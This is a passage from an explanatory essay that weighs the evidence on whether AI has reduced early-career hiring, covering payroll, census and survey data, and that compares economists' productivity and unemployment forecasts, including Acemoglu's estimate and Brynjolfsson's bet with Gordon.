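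When Lambert and Schindler examined remote work and AI exposure separately, an occupation two standard deviations higher on either measure had a junior share of new hires about 5 percentage points lower by 2025. When they put both measures into the same regression, the remote-work effect stayed and the AI effect shrank sharply, often to a level they could not distinguish from zero. They also found that employers that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 went on to hire relatively fewer juniors than similar employers that had not. They could not test AI as directly because they had no comparable record of which employers had adopted it.

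Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran almost the same regression on the ADP data and got the opposite result. For each standard deviation of AI exposure, the junior share of hires was 1.1 points lower in 2025 than in 2019. Adding remote work to the regression increased the AI effect to 1.5 points, and remote work was now associated with slightly more junior hiring. They attribute the conflict to the different samples. It may also come from different definitions of a junior, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues use age, while Lambert and Schindler use job titles and work histories.

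Starting the comparison in 2019 also makes the AI explanation look stronger. The AI effect was already −0.6 points in 2018, so the later decline is about 0.9 points measured from 2018, compared with 1.5 points measured from 2019.

A simpler test is to look only at occupations that people cannot do from home. Some of these, such as bank teller, receptionist and office clerk, involve many tasks that AI could do. Young workers' employment still grew more slowly in the more exposed of these occupations, so remote work can't be the whole explanation.

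The effects of remote work and AI may also be connected. The economist David Deming argues in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* (Forked Lightning) that the pandemic separated junior jobs into routine, machine-readable tasks. If so, remote work made those tasks easier to automate, and some of remote work's effect is also an effect of AI.

### Weak points in the payroll evidence

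Two results in the August 2026 appendix are harder for Brynjolfsson and colleagues to answer. First, the within-firm estimate for the most exposed quintile shrank from 11.7 log points to 5.3 under the original sample rules. Its p-value rose from 0.02 to 0.26, so if there were no real difference, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this large about a quarter of the time. The fourth quintile's estimate of 12.8 log points remained significant.

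With looser rules that admit more small firms, both declines are significant, at 6.8 log points for the most exposed quintile and 11.3 for the fourth. But the fourth quintile still declines more, while under a simple AI explanation the most exposed occupations should lose the most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had also improved how they match job titles to occupations and fill in missing ones, and they report that the within-firm estimates were the most sensitive to these changes. Their February finding that the decline starts in 2024 came before these changes.

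The gap is also much smaller in national survey data. In the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau, young people's employment grew 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024, and the 95% range includes zero. The ADP difference for the same years is 13.2 points.

The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, where exposed young workers did worse than unexposed ones by 21 points in the survey and 23 in the ADP data. They disagree most in education, health and public administration, where exposed young workers did 25 points better in the survey but 7 points worse in the ADP data. Professional, information and financial services employ 34% of the young workers in the ADP data but 22% nationally, so the ADP sample gives extra weight to the industries where the gap is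 largest.

Much of the disagreement is about the comparison group. In the ADP data, young people's employment in the least exposed occupations grew by 11% to 17% in every broad sector. Among full-time workers in the national survey, it did not grow. Part of the ADP gap may therefore reflect fast growth in manual and care jobs at firms that stayed in business and kept using ADP. The Census Bureau also revised its population weights in 2024. Counting survey respondents without weights roughly doubles the national difference, to 4.7 points, which is still far below the 13.2 in the ADP data.

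### Evidence from other data

Government records, which do not depend on ADP's customers, also show a large decline. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses records linking workers to employers to compare industries within states by their exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth, employment of 22–24-year-olds fell 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's launch, mainly because employers hired less, but it was stable in less-exposed industries. The pattern appears in most sectors.

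Tucker's study is the best outside support for the payroll result, but the timing it reports is puzzling. Tucker finds that hiring dropped immediately after the launch. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider that timing implausible, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not find it within firms. Tucker also finds some evidence that trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic. The data classify people by industry, so an accountant and a janitor at the same bank count as equally exposed.

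Other researchers measure who actually uses AI. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use to official employment records. Iscenko and Curto Millet report that Humlum and Vestergaard found precisely zero effect on earnings and hours, and no change in job creation or destruction at workplaces that adopted AI. Early-career employment did decline in Denmark, but their comparison of adopters with non-adopters did not point to AI as the cause. According to Frank and colleagues, a later round again found zero effect on earnings, even where chatbot use had become nearly universal.

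This is a more direct test than a list of exposed occupations, and it is evidence against a large early effect. It can still miss some effects, because firms choose whether to adopt AI and growing firms may adopt it sooner. A company can also hire fewer beginners before it adopts any AI because it expects better AI next year.

American evidence on adoption suggests the opposite. Frank and colleagues cite a study in which firms that advertised for specialists to introduce generative AI cut junior employment relative to other firms from 2023. In the ADP data, employment of the most exposed young workers fell about 19% in the states that use Claude most, and the decline was smallest in the states that use it least. The state comparison is only weak evidence, because states that use AI more may also differ in other ways.

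In the newest test, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) use the government's monthly household survey to measure unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026. They reason that AI may only now be common enough at work to have a visible effect. Unemployment did not jump compared with the previous four summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one raised the rate by nearly two points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. Occupations open to remote work showed some sign of higher unemployment.

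That is good evidence against a sudden collapse in summer 2026. It is weaker evidence about the payroll gap, because most of that gap had opened by 2025 and is already present in the earlier summers. The survey also includes only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 in a typical month.

Employment in exposed occupations can also fall while the unemployment rate stays the same, without either figure being wrong. Suppose that of 1,000 young people in the labor force, 500 work in exposed occupations, 450 work elsewhere and 50 are unemployed. Later, 440 work in exposed occupations, 510 work elsewhere and 50 are unemployed. The unemployment rate is 5% both times, but exposed employment has fallen 12% and is 22% lower than if it had kept pace with employment elsewhere. Someone who leaves accounting to wait tables is no longer counted in exposed employment, but she isn't counted as unemployed.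 The same is true if she goes to graduate school and stops looking for work, because she has then left the labor force.

Graduates who cannot find office jobs may take jobs that non-graduates would have had, which would raise unemployment in both groups. This complicates comparisons between them. The Economic Policy Institute, in *Class of 2026*, takes the rise in unemployment among both young graduates and young non-graduates over three years as a sign that AI is probably not responsible.

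### How far each rival explanation reaches

Interest rates explain the start of the slump better than its length. Tucker estimates that they could account for up to a quarter of young workers' relative decline through mid-2025. The payroll gap kept widening after rates began to fall, so they probably account for less of the latest figure, unless firms take years to resume hiring.

The end of the pandemic boom explains the fall up to November 2022 but little of what followed. How much remote work explains depends on which data are right. In the ADP data, it explains at most about 3 of the 18 points, while in Lambert and Schindler's data it leaves little for AI to explain.

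Of the alternative explanations, education could account for the largest share of the estimate, half or more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues object that education, remote work and interest rates would not predict losses concentrated among young people in occupations where users hand whole tasks to AI. This is their best argument that AI caused the gap, but the regression behind it includes only measures of Claude use and does not adjust for education. It therefore can't rule out that those occupations lost young workers because they depend on graduates.

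## Between those who expect slow change and those who expect mass job loss

The payroll records end in June 2026, and much of the dispute is about what happens after that. Some people expect AI to change work slowly, with small effects on total output and employment over the next decade. Others expect it to cause mass job loss within a few years. Brynjolfsson can be quoted in support of either side, because he thinks AI will be a bigger change than the Industrial Revolution but expects an ordinary unemployment rate in 2030.

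### Small gains over ten years

Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2024, has made the best-known gradualist forecast. He estimates how much AI will raise total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. His formula multiplies four numbers. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put their own numbers into the same formula and got a gain ten times as large. The MIT Stone Center, in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, compares the two:

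| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could affect, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that is profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labor's share of value added | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

In Acemoglu's version, using AI is profitable for 23% of the 20%, or 4.6% of all tasks. AI saves 27% of labor costs on those tasks, and labor makes up a little over half of value added, so the overall cost saving on them is about 14%. Multiplying 14% by 4.6% gives roughly 0.66%. Most of the tenfold difference comes from the first two rows, which are guesses about the future.

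Acemoglu's estimate is low partly because studies of AI at work mostly cover easy tasks with a clear right answer, and he expects smaller gains on hard ones, such as diagnosing a persistent cough. He also points out, according to MIT Sloan, that large companies do most of the investing in AI, while many of the tasks it could help with are in small and medium-sized firms.

Acemoglu gave the 0.66% figure in Fortune (2024). *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by June 2026 his estimate was about 0.55%, with about 5% of tasks automated and GDP 1% to 1.5% higher. He said huge gains would need something close to artificial general intelligence, which he doubts is near.

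But Acemoglu told the Washington Post, in remarks that MIT News reproduced, that progress had accelerated around the start of 2026 and that AI agents were now much better at coding and simple cognitive tasks. His forecast hardly moved, which is odd because better agents should raise the first two inputs. Doubling both would lift the result to about 2.7%, which is still modest.

Workers could be harmed even if productivity gains are small. Suppose a task costs $100 when done by a person and $95 when done by a machine. If the firm buys the machine, the worker loses $100 of pay, but the economy saves only $5. Acemoglu's forecast is therefore compatible with a good deal of harm, and he worries about displacement and inequality.

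Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, expects AI to raise productivity somewhat but doubts that it can automate enough tasks to transform the economy. He bases his doubts on history. In Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025), he said that smartphones and apps were minor compared with "trucks instead of horses" and airplanes instead of trains.

### Half of entry-level office jobs

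Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Elon Musk has gone further, saying that in a benign future "probably none of us will have a job," according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* Goldman Sachs, by contrast, expects unemployment to rise by about half a percentage point while workers adjust, according to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*.

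Amodei has repeated his warning since. In July 2026 Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*). Both men could be right, because McCrory was describing the present and the five years in Amodei's warning run until 2030. But the labor market would have to change very quickly for Amodei's warning to come true.

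If unemployment rose from 5% to 15% in five years while the labor force and working hours stayed the same, employment would fall by about 11%. If output grew by 2.5% a year over the same period, output per worker would have to grow by almost 5% a year, about twice the recent rate. Without such fast productivity growth, unemployment could reach 15% only if output grew more slowly or fell, as in a deep recession.

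### Why the gains might come late

Brynjolfsson is close to the alarmists in his view of how powerful the technology is. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘It’s not going away’*, that machines once augmented muscles and now augment minds, and he expects the change to be "bigger and 10 times faster" than the Industrial Revolution. He places himself between Silicon Valley's catastrophists and mainstream economists who expect AI to add fractions of a percent to productivity.

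His own forecast is closer to the economists'. In March 2025 he expected AI to add between a few tenths of a percentage point and a full point to annual productivity growth, according to the transcript in Krugman (2025), *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?* An extra point a year would leave output per hour about 10% higher after a decade. That is far above Acemoglu's forecast, but not a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Historians often date the Industrial Revolution to about 1760–1840, so "10 times faster" would mean eight years. Brynjolfsson may have raised his forecast since, but the comparison makes more sense as a judgment of AI's eventual importance than as a forecast for this decade.

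Brynjolfsson expects the gains to arrive late because of what he, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve. When factories first bought electric motors in the 1880s, they put one big motor where the steam engine had been and changed little else. Large gains came 30 or 40 years later, after managers had spread small motors around the building and rearranged the work. Companies that adopt AI also have to retrain people and redesign jobs, and national accounts mostly do not count this effort as investment.

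Productivity statistics can understate progress while a firm reorganizes around AI and overstate it afterward. Suppose 100 employees each make one unit a day. Their firm assigns 10 of them to redesign the work around AI, so output falls to 90 and measured productivity falls by 10%. When the redesign is finished, all 100 work in production again and make 1.2 units each. Measured productivity rises by a third, from 0.9 to 1.2, though the lasting improvement over the original one unit is only 20%.

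Brynjolfsson expects AI to raise productivity much sooner than electricity did because people can use it without special equipment or skills. But his theory that gains follow a period of investment is hard to refute, because its supporters can explain weak productivity figures as a sign that firms are still investing and strong ones as the first returns.

### The bet with Gordon

Brynjolfsson bet Gordon $400 that productivity growth in American private nonfarm business would average more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Gordon pointed out that the average in the 2010s was only 1.1%, as Andrew McAfee recounts in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* (2026). In June 2026 Brynjolfsson said he was already ahead. Fourteen forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average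 over 1.8 percent per year* gave him a 66% chance of winning.

That looks low beside an estimate from Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers. Furman estimated that productivity had grown by an average of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, according to Feng Difan's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. If his measure is close to the one used in the bet, Brynjolfsson needs growth of only about 1.3% a year from here to win.

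But Furman thinks AI has contributed perhaps half a percentage point in total since 2019. Without that contribution, the average would still be about 2.0% and Brynjolfsson would still be winning. The bet is a fair test of Gordon's pessimism about productivity, but a win for Brynjolfsson would be weak evidence that AI was the reason Gordon was wrong.

Furman's half point casts some doubt on Acemoglu's forecast too, since it is nearly as large as the gain Acemoglu expects over ten years. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Furman was talking about output per hour, which also rises when workers get more equipment.

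### What the productivity figures show so far

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson wrote in the Financial Times that the AI productivity take-off was finally visible. The government had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while estimates of output remained strong, which would mean that each worker had produced more (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Brynjolfsson calculated productivity growth of about 2.7% for 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade, and wrote that the economy was entering a "harvest phase." He cautioned that confirming a trend would take several more periods of growth. That month Acemoglu gave a podcast interview titled *AI Is Not Improving Productivity* (2026).

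Few dispute that output per hour has grown faster, but there is disagreement about why. In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, Luck cites a San Francisco Fed measure of total factor productivity that removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder. It grew by 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%. One year of data is weak evidence, but rapid, broad technological progress should have raised this measure.

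Carollo, Crane and other Federal Reserve staff reach a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026). They consider AI's effect on productivity small so far and attribute the recent pickup to forces that were at work before generative AI spread. Rock, who helped devise the J-curve, partly agrees. He told McAfee that the AI in today's figures is probably the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is still too new to show up. On Rock's account, Brynjolfsson could be right about AI and productivity even if the figures don't show the effect of ChatGPT.

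A common objection to Brynjolfsson's reading, raised in The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*, is that spending on data centers, rather than better use of AI, may have raised GDP. But the spending explains little. In Furman (2026), *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, a simulation with the Federal Reserve's economic model puts its effect at only about 0.3% of GDP, because the United States imports most of the equipment. The Decoder article also points out that Brynjolfsson co-founded an AI consulting firm, which is a reason to check his claims against other people's. The firm is Workhelix, and McAfee and Rock are also co-founders.

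Furman wrote in the same November article that signs of productivity gains from AI exist if you squint, but "are debatable and not large." That describes the evidence better than "take-off" does. He and Brynjolfsson disagree less about the future than about the present. Furman expects productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, and that one-point increase is the top of the range Brynjolfsson gave Krugman. Furman even says some firms are on the downward part of the J-curve, with staff spending hours on AI they have not yet learned to use well.

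### Total employment and the first jobs to go

In an August 2026 interview with the Washington Post, Brynjolfsson said there was "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction." He expects that by 2030 AI will be far more capable, productivity will be growing faster and the unemployment rate will be "somewhere in its historical range," according to extracts in Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely*.

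The "historical range" is wide, since American unemployment has reached 10% in bad recessions. But it has stayed above 10% for long only in the Great Depression, so Brynjolfsson and Amodei have made nearly opposite forecasts for the same year. Others share Brynjolfsson's expectation of powerful AI and ordinary employment. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but only a small fall in the share of people in the labor force, in line with demographic change.

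Brynjolfsson and Amodei agree that beginners are hurt first. Brynjolfsson expects experienced workers such as senior programmers to stay in demand while the labor market is "closing the on-ramp" for beginners, though the gap in his payroll data is far smaller than the half of entry-level office jobs that Amodei says could disappear. Furman also takes the risk to beginners seriously. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), he estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the Council of Economic Advisers did with 35 when he ran it. This is a manager's guess about an unusual office, but the staff he has in mind included recent graduates.

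A month before the Post interview, Brynjolfsson had sounded much more worried. He organized the statement "We Must Act Now" with Anton Korinek, Tom Cunningham and Ajay Agrawal, his critic in the Turing Trap debate. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement, *We Must Act Now* (2026), more than 200 people signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates. The statement says that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, over a much shorter time. It lists "large-scale job displacement" among the risks.

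The statement and the August forecast are compatible. The signers described what could happen over ten years, while Brynjolfsson described what he thinks is likely by 2030, and a person can prepare for an outcome without expecting it. Workers can also be displaced without the unemployment rate rising.

The forecast is harder to reconcile with "10 times faster." Earlier technologies gave people decades to retrain or retire, as Korinek pointed out when the statement appeared, but AI may give them only a few years. If change comes that fast, past unemployment rates are a poor guide to future ones. Brynjolfsson can consistently hold both views if most of the upheaval comes after 2030, or if new work appears as fast as old work disappears. The J-curve is a reason to expect a delay in the productivity figures, but it does not show that displaced people will find jobs.

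### Did he change his mind?

Brynjolfsson's published work does not show that he used to expect an apocalypse, although the words "now believes" in Slashdot's headline suggest he did. The first version of the payroll study, in August 2025, already found that overall employment was growing robustly. The August 2026 revision listed the absence of widespread job loss first among its findings, and the Post interview followed within weeks. He also remained just as concerned about young workers, calling the effects on entry-level jobs "real, persistent and widening."

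The revision changed the order and emphasis of the findings, and in the interview Brynjolfsson went beyond them with a forecast for 2030, which payroll records cannot directly support. But the 2025 study did not predict mass unemployment.

### Steering AI, and the agreement with Acemoglu

Brynjolfsson thinks policy can change the outcome. He told Krugman that, by default, wealth and power would end up with fewer and fewer people. In August he repeated his 2022 complaint that the tax code favors machines over workers. He also told the Observer that both blind optimism and fear can make people passive.

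John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, objected that the signers wanted policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing." He wrote that he was glad nobody had steered the steam engine (quoted in Axios, *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*). His objection is strong against letting officials choose which inventions to encourage, which Brynjolfsson also opposed in 2022. It is much weaker against taxing labor and capital equally, which requires no knowledge of where AI is heading. The statement is too short to make clear which of these its signers meant by steering, and this ambiguity probably helped it attract both left-wing and right-wing economists.

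Acemoglu signed it. In his July 2026 essay *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, which Huxiu published in Chinese, he also argues for equal tax rates on labor and capital. He shares Brynjolfsson's objection to AI that imitates people, but he thinks AI truly complements workers only if it makes new tasks possible. Helping them do existing tasks faster is not enough, so an assistant that only speeds up support agents' chats would not qualify.

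Brynjolfsson is puzzled that Acemoglu forecasts low productivity gains while also believing AI could deliver significant ones. "I don't get how he has such low productivity numbers," Brynjolfsson told Lichtenberg. The two beliefs are consistent if the low forecast is for AI on its present course and the significant gains depend on changing that course. Brynjolfsson still expects AI to achieve far more on its present course than Acemoglu does.
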